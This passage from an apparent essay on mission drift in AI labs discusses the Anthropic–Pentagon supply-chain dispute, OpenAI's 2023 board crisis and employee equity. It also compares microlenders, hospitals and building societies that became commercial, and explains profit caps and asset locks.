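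In the second ruling, the judges treated a safety practice as the source of the risk, relying on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so similar reasoning could apply to a rival in a dispute with the Pentagon.

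Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). That risk nearly matches the definition of coercive isomorphism, since a penalty for one company also warns the others. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, though he based this on only three major cases since 2018.

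The Pentagon has replaced Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) described the fast-tracked migration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and the department later said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Whether the theory can explain the refusal

The Pentagon plainly put coercive pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic did not give way. The simplest explanation is that it didn't depend on the Pentagon financially. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to conform more when they depend more on whoever is pressuring them.

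However, Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract. Hegseth had originally threatened to make military contractors cut ties with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, and they supply most of Anthropic's computing power. Amodei still refused to back down. The eventual restrictions were much narrower, but he could not have been sure of that in February.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg offer a different explanation in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They call Anthropic a socially oriented for-profit, whose business exists mainly to carry out its mission. Since its 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI has worked more like an income-generating for-profit, whose surplus can pay for a foundation's charitable work. OpenAI can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a way to fund that work, while Anthropic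 has to defend the contract itself as good for AI safety.

This may well describe how the two boards think, but structure can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had the same trust and legal form when it signed its Pentagon contract in 2025. Google was an ordinary for-profit corporation both when it gave up Project Maven and when it dropped its pledge. Eldar and Ørberg also don't show that Anthropic's trustees had any part in the refusal.

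Anthropic's refusal was also narrow, since it accepted government work in general and refused two uses. Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. In December Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector security teams through an Amazon government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

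OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and critics said it lacked the constraints that Anthropic had sought. OpenAI says its contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It set out these limits in principles published in July, Broadband Breakfast reported. They closely resemble Anthropic's terms, so the labs' written rules may have converged again, this time on restrictions. But OpenAI also wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Written limits don't show what a company would give up to enforce them, and only Anthropic has lost a customer over its limits.

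The theory fits all this better if it describes the field as a whole rather than each organization. The Pentagon's suppliers did become more alike, but partly because the one that disagreed is no longer among them. This exclusion resembles competition, except that a government official, rather than market pressure, removed the company. But reading the theory this way makes it as hard to refute as resource dependence theory, because a company that suffers for not conforming now also counts as support.

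### Whether legal forms converged as well

Three of the labs adopted public benefit corporation status or its Nevada equivalent: Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025.

OpenAI's restructuring provides the clearest evidence of imitation. When OpenAI announced its plan in May 2025, it said that public benefit corporations had become the standard form for other labs working toward human-level AI, and named Anthropic and xAI. But xAI had given up benefit status about a year earlier. OpenAI was relying on an outdated view of its field, which is hard to explain as a response to market conditions. Coercion also played a part, because investors had made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring. That explains why OpenAI changed its structure at all, while imitation helps explain which form it chose.

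The companies are still controlled in quite different ways. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI's business, while a trust with no financial interest can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Organizations often adopt a respected formal structure but keep their daily work separate from it, which researchers call decoupling. A shared legal form may therefore be weak evidence of who makes the decisions or what they decide.

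Lévesque argues that the labs have different structures but their conduct is converging on for-profit goals. The labs' changes to their military rules in 2024 and 2025 fit her argument well. Anthropic's refusal does not fit her stronger claim that financial interest always wins, unless the company expected its reputation to be worth more than the contract and everything else it risked.

### Telling imitation from a common response to the same market

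Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether Google was imitating OpenAI or responding to the market. If Google's executives discussed OpenAI's new policy before they discussed any contract, that would suggest imitation. If they began with a forecast of defence spending, that would suggest a response to the market.

When something affects all the labs at once, timing helps distinguish imitation from separate responses. Labs that respond separately to a new Pentagon budget should change their rules soon after it, in no particular order, while imitators should wait until a respected rival has changed its rules. The four changes came at intervals of three to five months, which is compatible with both explanations.

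Copied details are more revealing, especially useless or mistaken ones like OpenAI's reference to xAI. A lab that loosened its military rules with no prospect of military customers would also be useful evidence, because it would have had little commercial reason to change them. Four companies are too few for statistics to settle the matter.

Coercion should produce different evidence. If the full court lets the designation stand and other labs then remove restrictions from the models they sell to the Pentagon, fear of the same treatment would be a likely explanation. That explanation would be stronger if labs with no military business kept their restrictions.

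## Employees and partners who hold equity

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that some employees and suppliers are a stronger source of pressure for profit at OpenAI and Anthropic than investors are. Both labs gave large stakes in their future profits to employees and suppliers they could not operate without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". The labs' founders had expected the pressure to come from investors, so they limited what investors could do.

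Employees who earn only a salary usually want a stable employer, and suppliers that receive only cash want a customer that can pay its bills. Equity gives both a reason to favour riskier, more profitable choices. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds shares worth $10 million. If a delay for safety testing lowered the company's value by 10%, she would lose $1 million, or two and a half years' salary. An outside investor with the same shares would lose as much, but the engineer can also resign, and if enough colleagues follow her, the company cannot build its models.

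The labs had little choice but to offer equity, because start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay what scarce researchers can demand. The main evidence for the idea that equity holders contribute to mission drift is what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Several of the people involved testified about it in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

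The board's legal position was strong. It governed the whole organization, most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced the dismissal. Confino (2023) noted in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that even Microsoft had no say.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors fired Altman, explaining only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.

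By Saturday, a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead the purchase at a valuation of $86 billion. Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected a lower price or no sale at all. The American Bazaar reported testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff.

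Altman, Brockman and Microsoft negotiated with the four directors all weekend without reaching an agreement, according to Fortune (2023). The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees wrote to the board, threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them. They also claimed that the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*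 (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director three days earlier.

Altman returned late on Tuesday, and the share sale was back on track. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Taylor (2023) wrote that he would step aside once the board had completed its transitional tasks, but he was still chairman when he testified in 2026.

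Microsoft had some influence over the choice of OpenAI's next board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

### Why legal control was not enough

| Party | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
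| Nonprofit board | Dismiss the chief executive and appoint another | Make employees stay |
| Employees | Resign together | Vote out a director |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff and provide the computing power they needed | Block the dismissal |
| Thrive Capital and other buyers | Cancel the share purchase or lower the price | Choose the chief executive |

The board still had its legal powers, so the directors could have refused to resign and kept control of an organization with almost no employees. But Microsoft would then have had the researchers as well as its existing licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and it had no duty to OpenAI's mission. A board that believes its own lab has become dangerous may be right to let it collapse, but only if the dangerous work then stops. Microsoft's offer meant the work would have continued at a company the board did not control.

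The staff's threat to resign also depended on Microsoft's offer to hire them together, because employees who resigned without it would have given up valuable shares and scattered across the industry. Nadella testified that Microsoft estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to bring over Altman and his colleagues.

### Money, poor communication or loyalty

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* presents its account of the crisis as partly speculative. The share sale makes a financial motive plausible. If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million, although former employees and other investors could sell too.

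The board's poor communication probably mattered at least as much. Its members had long been worried. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (RTÉ). McCauley described resistance to oversight and repeated crises (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Even Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman has denied trying to deceive the board and has spoken of misunderstandings.

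Employees heard almost none of this in November 2023. McCauley testified that the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Nadella said he never found out what the lack of candour was. Sutskever blamed his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice.

Many employees may also have signed out of loyalty, or because they believed in the mission. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). An employee who thought OpenAI was the best hope for safe AI had a reason to sign even without equity.

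Money was probably not the only motive, since 97% of the staff signed the letter. The signers almost certainly included recent hires who had little equity to sell, and others who did not want to be among the last to refuse. Sutskever's change of mind is harder to interpret. He was the only one of the four directors who held equity and the only one who signed. But he had put that equity at risk by helping to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed.

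If OpenAI's board had explained itself well, it might have split the staff and survived losing a quarter of them. It would still have needed the consent of the rest, although OpenAI's governing documents did not require it. The superstakeholder thesis is right about that, even if it overstates the role of money.

Some scholars think the directors are the greater danger. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that both labs raise billions from investors who want a profit and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. Someone who shares their view could say that the staff and Microsoft rescued OpenAI from directors who answered to nobody.

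### Tying pay and debt to the mission

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests, as one remedy, paying employees in performance share units, which typically deliver shares after three years, with the number depending on results. A lab could give out more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would have a lot of influence over employees' pay. A board that was itself drifting from the mission would be a poor judge, so the chapter suggests using an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead.

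Three years may be enough to discover that a model is biased, but a danger that appears after twenty years would come too late to affect anyone's shares. Recruits would be unlikely to accept a much longer wait. Paying staff less after an accident also gives them a reason not to report one.

The other remedy is debt that becomes more expensive if the company abandons its mission. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" pays little interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A lab could use the borrowed money to pay employees in cash, which would create fewer superstakeholders. The remaining shareholders would lose money if the lab drifted from its mission.

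For example, suppose a company has 100 million shares and its debt would convert into another 25 million. Conversion would reduce the existing shareholders' stake from 100% to 80%. Leaving aside the debt that conversion cancels, they would still profit from abandoning the mission if doing so raised the company's value by more than 25%. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Shareholders who have seen such growth might not be deterred by losing a fifth of their stake.

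The main objection in the chapter is that too few investors might buy such debt, since a private start-up cannot offer it to the general public. Anthropic can now do so, and its reserves would also let it pay more of its staff in cash. A harder problem is that researchers who don't believe the warnings about AI can work for a competitor that attaches no conditions to their shares. The only lab to adopt these remedies would therefore have more trouble hiring.

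### When employees resist drift

Employees who are hard to replace can also protect a mission. In Hart and Zingales's model, small shareholders accept a harmful bid because each has almost no effect on the outcome. A leading researcher has much more influence, so by the same logic she should feel more responsible for the outcome.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and several colleagues acted on such concerns when they left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure did not stop OpenAI from becoming a product company, and it removed people who might have argued for caution. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which weakens criticism from inside.

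Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, left OpenAI at the end of 2024 after it dissolved her team. She testified that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned earlier that year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The risk of losing equity gave people a reason to keep quiet even after they left. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned.

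Employees have also protested together, as in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Whether such a letter can slow a lab depends largely on what its signers will do next. In 2023 OpenAI's employees made specific demands and threatened to leave imminently unless the board met them, and another employer was ready to hire them all. Drift, by contrast, usually happens through many small decisions, none of which seems worth resigning over, and people who leave over safety do so at different times. Even if they all moved to a competitor that built the same models, they would not slow the work.

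Equity holders are more likely to resist mission drift once they have sold some of their shares, because they then depend less on the company for money. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described a 2025 buyback in which people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, for at most $2 million each. However, many Anthropic employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, any safety decision that lowers the share price reduces the value of what they hold.

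Anthropic's leaders are aware of the problem. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is probably a weak filter, because most candidates can guess the answer the company wants, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching before they apply.

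### The giving pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price. That would leave them about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches gifts from longer-serving staff three to one and gifts from newer staff one to one. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. The totals depend on the share price and on whether people keep their promises.

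Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, then worth about $80 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund's stake may grow by two percentage points each time the company's valuation rises more than 50% above the offering price.

These pledges reduce what people gain personally from a higher share price, but they don't make a lower price easier to accept. If a safety decision halved the company's value, the founders would lose $14 billion of the money they planned to keep, and their charities would lose $56 billion. A founder who believes that donations save lives might find the charities' loss harder to justify.

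The pledges could also make Anthropic's outside critics more dependent on its success. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Some of the people best qualified to judge whether Anthropic has drifted may soon work for organizations whose budgets depend on the value of its shares.

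## What happened when microlenders, hospitals and mutuals became commercial

Investors, imitation and employees' shares can all pull an organization away from its mission, but there are too few AI labs to show how often this happens. Other fields have a longer record. Hundreds of American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit companies, and dozens of charities that lent to the poor have become banks or finance companies. Ten British building societies, which were savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers, gave up that ownership structure between 1989 and 2000.

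### Two share offerings in microfinance

Microlenders, many of which began as charities, make very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM turned its lending business into a shareholder-owned bank, and people in the industry have worried about mission drift ever since, as Mersland and Strøm recount in *Microfinance mission drift?* (2010).

The worry grew in 2007, when the owners of Compartamos, a Mexican lender that had also started as a charity, sold about 30% of its shares to the public for about $450 million. Mersland and Strøm describe this as a fortune for a handful of people, although the founding charity and development investors owned about two thirds of the bank. The owners sold shares they already held, so the bank received no new money to lend, and the usual defence of going public, that it raises capital to reach more poor people, did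 not apply.

Critics objected mainly to the interest rates that had made the shares so valuable. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, estimated that Compartamos earned about 68% a year on its loans, compared with an average of about 17% at four of the world's largest microlenders that named poverty reduction as their main mission. Compartamos's average loan was still only $450, so its clients were hardly rich, and it had moved furthest from a charity's usual practice in the rates it charged.

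SKS, an Indian lender with similar origins, raised about $350 million in August 2010. In Andhra Pradesh, its home state, several lenders were competing for the same villages, and many borrowers had taken out several loans at once. That autumn, newspapers linked dozens of suicides to pressure from debt collectors. The state government restricted how lenders could collect, and most borrowers there stopped repaying. SKS lost about 90% of its market value within two years.

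Years of very fast growth preceded the share sale, and investors had funded that growth partly because they expected to sell their shares. The crisis began two months after the sale, too soon for the sale to have caused it. The pressure to grow before a share sale may therefore matter more than the sale itself.

### Whether lenders left their poorest clients

Both offerings were exceptional, so they don't show the usual outcome. Mersland and Strøm studied 379 microlenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008, using data from rating agencies. Their main measure of mission drift was the average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less, and they found that it had not risen. MicroCapital put the average loan at $747, adjusted for purchasing power, and reported that it fell by 2.2% between 1999 and 2007. Average incomes in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period,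 so loans shrank considerably relative to incomes.

Other measures were mostly reassuring too. Lenders made more loans in rural areas and to groups whose members guarantee one another's debts, and both kinds of loan usually go to poorer clients. However, fewer lenders gave preference to women.

This null result covers the industry as a whole and may hide drift at some lenders. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that average loan size could have fallen because lenders with smaller loans entered the sample late. They found no tendency for older lenders to make larger loans, which counts against gradual drift, but one of their regressions suggested that a given lender made larger loans as it aged.

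The researchers then examined which lenders made larger loans. Average loan size rose with both profit and cost per client, and the effect of cost was about one and a half times as large. A lender that wants more profit therefore has a reason to move away from poor clients, but also a reason to cut costs, which makes small loans easier for it to afford. Mersland and Strøm think the two effects roughly cancelled out.

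They did not separately examine lenders that had changed their legal form, and they called for a rigorous study of such changes. One earlier study they review covered 39 charities that had become regulated lenders and found stronger finances with no loss of mission. Robert Christen reached a similar conclusion about Latin America in CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001), even though regulated lenders there made much larger loans than charities did. By contrast, a later comparison by Robert Cull and colleagues found that commercial lenders made larger loans and focused less on women, and they concluded that commercialization was bad for the poor.

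### Why a larger average loan proves little

Armendáriz and Szafarz argue that comparisons like Cull's cannot establish drift, because a lender's average loan can grow for three reasons. The lender may replace poor clients with better-off ones, which is drift. It may add better-off clients and use the profit from them to serve more poor clients, which is cross-subsidy. Or it may lend more to existing clients after they repay earlier loans.

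In this made-up example, a lender has 900 poor clients who borrow $150 each, while better-off clients would borrow $600 each. The average loan doubles to $300 in each row.

| Reason | Poor clients at $150 | Better-off clients at $600 | Existing clients now at $300 | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 600 | 300 | 0 | $300 |
| Cross-subsidy | 1,200 | 600 | 0 | $300 |
| Clients who have grown | 0 | 0 | 900 | $300 |

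The lender in the first row has dropped a third of its poor clients, while the lender in the second now serves a third more. Average loan size doesn't distinguish them. Counting poor clients would show the difference, but poverty is much harder to measure than loan size.

Armendáriz and Szafarz also built a model of when a lender that wants to reach as many people as possible will give up on the poor. In simplified form, a poor client costs the lender c₁ and a better-off client costs c₂, including the money tied up in the loan. The lender counts each better-off client as a fraction δ of a poor one. If both costs are positive, it leaves the poor when

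δ > c₂ / c₁

A lender with $100,000 that spends $100 on each poor client or $60 on each better-off one can serve 1,000 poor people or 1,667 better-off ones. If δ is 0.5, the better-off clients count as 833 poor ones and the lender stays with the poor. If δ is 0.7, they count as 1,167 and the lender switches to the better-off. Costs are the same in both cases, so the higher cost of serving the poor doesn't explain drift by itself. Drift also depends on how much the lender's managers care about whom they serve.

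If each better-off client earns the lender $20 instead of costing it money, even a lender that cares only about the poor (δ = 0) would take on such clients, because five of them pay for one more poor client. Since nobody can observe δ, this lender can look much the same from outside as one that is drifting.

Loan sizes are also hard to compare between countries because incomes differ. Among the ten largest microlenders in 2007, the average loan was about $175 at the four with an explicit poverty mission and $1,065 at the other six. As a share of each country's average income in 2006, the figures were 25% and 35%, so much of the gap reflected where the lenders worked.

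A broad enough mission can also make drift nearly impossible to show. *Redefining mission drift in microfinance* found that ASA, a large lender in Bangladesh, described its target clients so broadly that most of the population fitted, although its average loan of only $67 makes it look committed to serving the poor. An AI lab that promises to benefit humanity has an even broader target.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

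Hospitals keep detailed records of who they treat and who dies, which makes their conversions easier to study. Between 1970 and 1995, about 330 of roughly 5,000 American nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, according to the Harvard economist Cutler. Most hospitals that convert have been losing money for years, and some would otherwise close. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore confuse the effect of the profit motive with the effect of a financial rescue.

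Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) tried to deal with this by comparing 237 hospitals that converted with 631 that did not. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* explains that they matched the two groups by size, teaching status and local market. They compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after. The conversions took place from 2003 to 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*.

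Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates rose by 0.1 points at the converting hospitals and 0.2 points at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014)). The shares of poor, disabled and minority patients did not change. Jha concluded that for-profit status is "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care (quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014)).

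These null results cover only patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Joynt and her colleagues had no reliable measure of charity care, the part of a nonprofit hospital's mission that a profit-seeking owner would have most reason to cut. They said they could not rule out a decline in charity care.

Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, measured services closer to that part of the mission. They followed 5,064 hospitals that were nonprofit at the start of their data, which ran from 1991 to 2019, and 509 of them converted. To separate the effect of conversion from that of financial trouble, they used changes in state law that affected whether hospitals converted. Some states require approval from the attorney general, approval from another agency, or a "certificate of need" for major investments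 and changes of ownership. The researchers scored each state from 0 to 3 on these requirements and based their estimates on 29 changes in the scores.

They found that for-profit hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Converted hospitals also had fewer intensive-care beds for trauma and psychiatric patients, provided less social work and performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patients became less satisfied. Emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals became busier, which suggests that some patients the converted hospitals no longer treated went there instead. People with business degrees replaced doctors on the boards.

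The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since a hospital can treat its Medicare patients as well as before while discouraging people who can't pay. They do disagree on profit. Herpfer and colleagues found no overall improvement, because the converted hospitals paid more tax and received less public support. Joynt's study found higher margins, which may partly reflect new managers and new capital at hospitals that had been doing badly. *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (Shen, 2003) supports this reading, since it found that margins also rose when hospitals became government-owned.

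A weakness of Herpfer and colleagues' method is that certificate-of-need laws restrict hospital investment directly, so the laws could affect beds and services even if no hospital converted. The researchers showed that each of the three hurdles separately reduced conversions and that the scores were unrelated to local competition. This makes the problem less likely to explain the results but does not remove it. Their study is also still a working paper, while Joynt's appeared in a leading medical journal.

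Nursing homes that became for-profit also later declined on some measures of quality, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement began before they converted, so the change of ownership can't explain all of it.

Ownership may matter more when money is short, so a study of ordinary years could miss its effect. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu, Malik and colleagues, 2025) examines hospitals that suddenly became less able to borrow. Deaths rose less at nonprofits than at for-profit hospitals, and most of the difference was among high-risk patients and those without private insurance. Nonprofits had larger cash reserves and were more willing to keep paying for staff and equipment at the expense of profit.

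A structure that prevents takeovers can protect a mission, but it can also protect managers who are bad at carrying it out. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were half as likely to be acquired as comparable for-profit hospitals.

### Building societies that became banks

A building society has no outside shareholders, so it can pass its surplus on to savers and borrowers through better interest rates. A 1986 law let societies convert into companies if their members agreed. When members voted to convert, they usually received free shares. Many customers of the Halifax, the largest society, received shares worth more than £1,000.

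| Society | Conversion | End of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989, listing | 2004, purchase by Santander |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995, sale to Lloyds | At conversion |
| National & Provincial | 1996, sale to Abbey National | At conversion |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997, listing | 2008, purchase by Santander |
| Bristol & West | 1997, sale to Bank of Ireland | At conversion |
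| Halifax | 1997, listing | 2001, merger with Bank of Scotland |
| Northern Rock | 1997, listing | 2008, nationalization |
| Woolwich | 1997, listing | 2000, purchase by Barclays |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999, sale to Halifax | At conversion |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000, listing | 2008, nationalization |

None of the ten is independent today. The six that listed their shares stayed independent for between three and fifteen years. Losing independence ended any chance that they would return to serving their members first, but it is not the same as mission drift, since a bank owned by Santander can still offer good mortgages.

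Northern Rock shows drift in conduct more clearly. The law requires building societies to raise at least half their funds from members' savings, but that rule stopped applying to Northern Rock when it converted. By 2007 savers supplied less than a quarter of its funds, and it borrowed most of the rest on financial markets to expand its mortgage lending. When those markets froze that summer, it could not replace the money. Building societies that stayed mutual could also fail, as the Dunfermline did in 2009 after losses on commercial property loans.

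The conversions also show a limit to Hart and Zingales's idea that companies should let shareholders vote on social questions. Voting protects a mission only as far as the voters care about people who have no vote. Building society members had a real vote on conversion, but they were dividing reserves that earlier members had built up, and the future members who would lose the benefit couldn't vote. From 1997 Nationwide, the largest society to remain mutual, made new customers promise any windfall from a conversion to charity, which removed most of their reason to vote for one.

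### Which conditions mattered most

Ownership alone doesn't explain well which organizations drifted from their missions. Most studies of microlenders found no general shift away from poor borrowers, and Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that legal status doesn't reliably indicate a lender's mission. Grameen Bank is a regulated bank that gives priority to reducing poverty, and some charities charge higher interest than commercial lenders.

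The evidence fits better with the idea that organizations drift when the unprofitable part of their mission is no longer required or paid for. Herpfer and colleagues noticed that the services hospitals cut after converting were the ones they had needed to provide to keep their tax exemption. They estimate that the community benefits from nonprofit hospitals are worth roughly as much as the tax breaks and other public support the hospitals receive. If so, nonprofit hospitals may have treated the poor more because the law made it worthwhile than out of loyalty to their mission. Northern Rock's borrowing also changed once a legal limit no longer applied.

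Competition can have the same effect by removing the profits that paid for the mission. A microlender that uses profits from better-off clients to support poor ones can no longer do so if a competitor takes the better-off clients. Fast growth seems to have worsened the problems at SKS and Northern Rock, although plenty of microlenders grew quickly without visible drift. In Mersland and Strøm's sample, client numbers rose by an average of 44% a year.

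No one has tested ownership, competition, regulation and growth against one another in a single sample, so this ranking is tentative. If it is right, becoming a PBC protects an AI lab less than it appears to. A PBC pays tax like any other company, and no tax break depends on how much safety work it does.

The speed of change also varied. Joynt found higher margins within two years, while Abbey National stayed independent for fifteen. Two years without visible change after a lab restructures would therefore be weak evidence that it has kept to its mission.

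### Why the comparison with AI labs is limited

Researchers can count both the patients a hospital treats and the people it turns away. An AI lab's mission is also meant to benefit people who never use its products and people who are not yet born. If a lab served these people less well, researchers would have no sign as visible as a nearby emergency room filling up.

The harms also differ in frequency. Joynt could compare death rates because her data covered nearly 6.7 million patients, according to Healthcare Dive. The disasters that AI labs were founded to prevent may never happen, or may happen once. If a lab's drift raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 99% to 95%. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the lab had drifted.

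Herpfer and colleagues studied 509 hospital conversions, but OpenAI is the only leading AI lab that began as a nonprofit and later moved its business into a company with ordinary stock. No similar lab stayed nonprofit long enough to serve as a comparison. Hospitals also usually converted because they were running out of money and patients still needed them, while OpenAI restructured when investors were eager to give it more money. Microlenders that sold shares during a boom are a closer match to OpenAI, but they have the fewest careful studies.

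## Caps on profit and locks on assets

A profit cap limits the total return an investor may receive, with the excess going to the mission. An asset lock legally bars an organization from distributing its assets to its owners or selling them below full value, usually even when it closes. Such a lock would have stopped the Halifax's members from dividing its reserves among themselves.

A profit cap and an asset lock each fill a gap that the other leaves. The owners of a company with a cap but no lock could accept modest dividends for twenty years, then sell the business and divide the proceeds. A lock alone would let them take out all the profit every year and would protect only what was left.

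### British community interest companies

Since 2005 Britain has had the community interest company (CIC), which has both a profit cap and an asset lock. A CIC is a limited company that trades for a social purpose, such as running a repair workshop or outdoor activities for teenagers. The CIC Regulator's *Asset locked body mystery revealed* (2019) explains how assets can leave a CIC. The company can sell an asset at full market value. It can also transfer one for less to another organization with an asset lock, but the regulator must consent unless the company's articles already name the recipient. When a CIC closes, any assets left after it pays its debts also go to an organization with an asset lock.

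Members of a CIC cannot vote this lock away, because the law requires it. An ordinary company can put a similar clause in its own rules, but Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021) points out that members who can make the rules can also amend them. They can make amendments harder by requiring a large majority. Some organizations prefer this weaker version. According to Co-operatives UK, a community benefit society might avoid the statutory lock because it would prevent the society from later becoming a charity.

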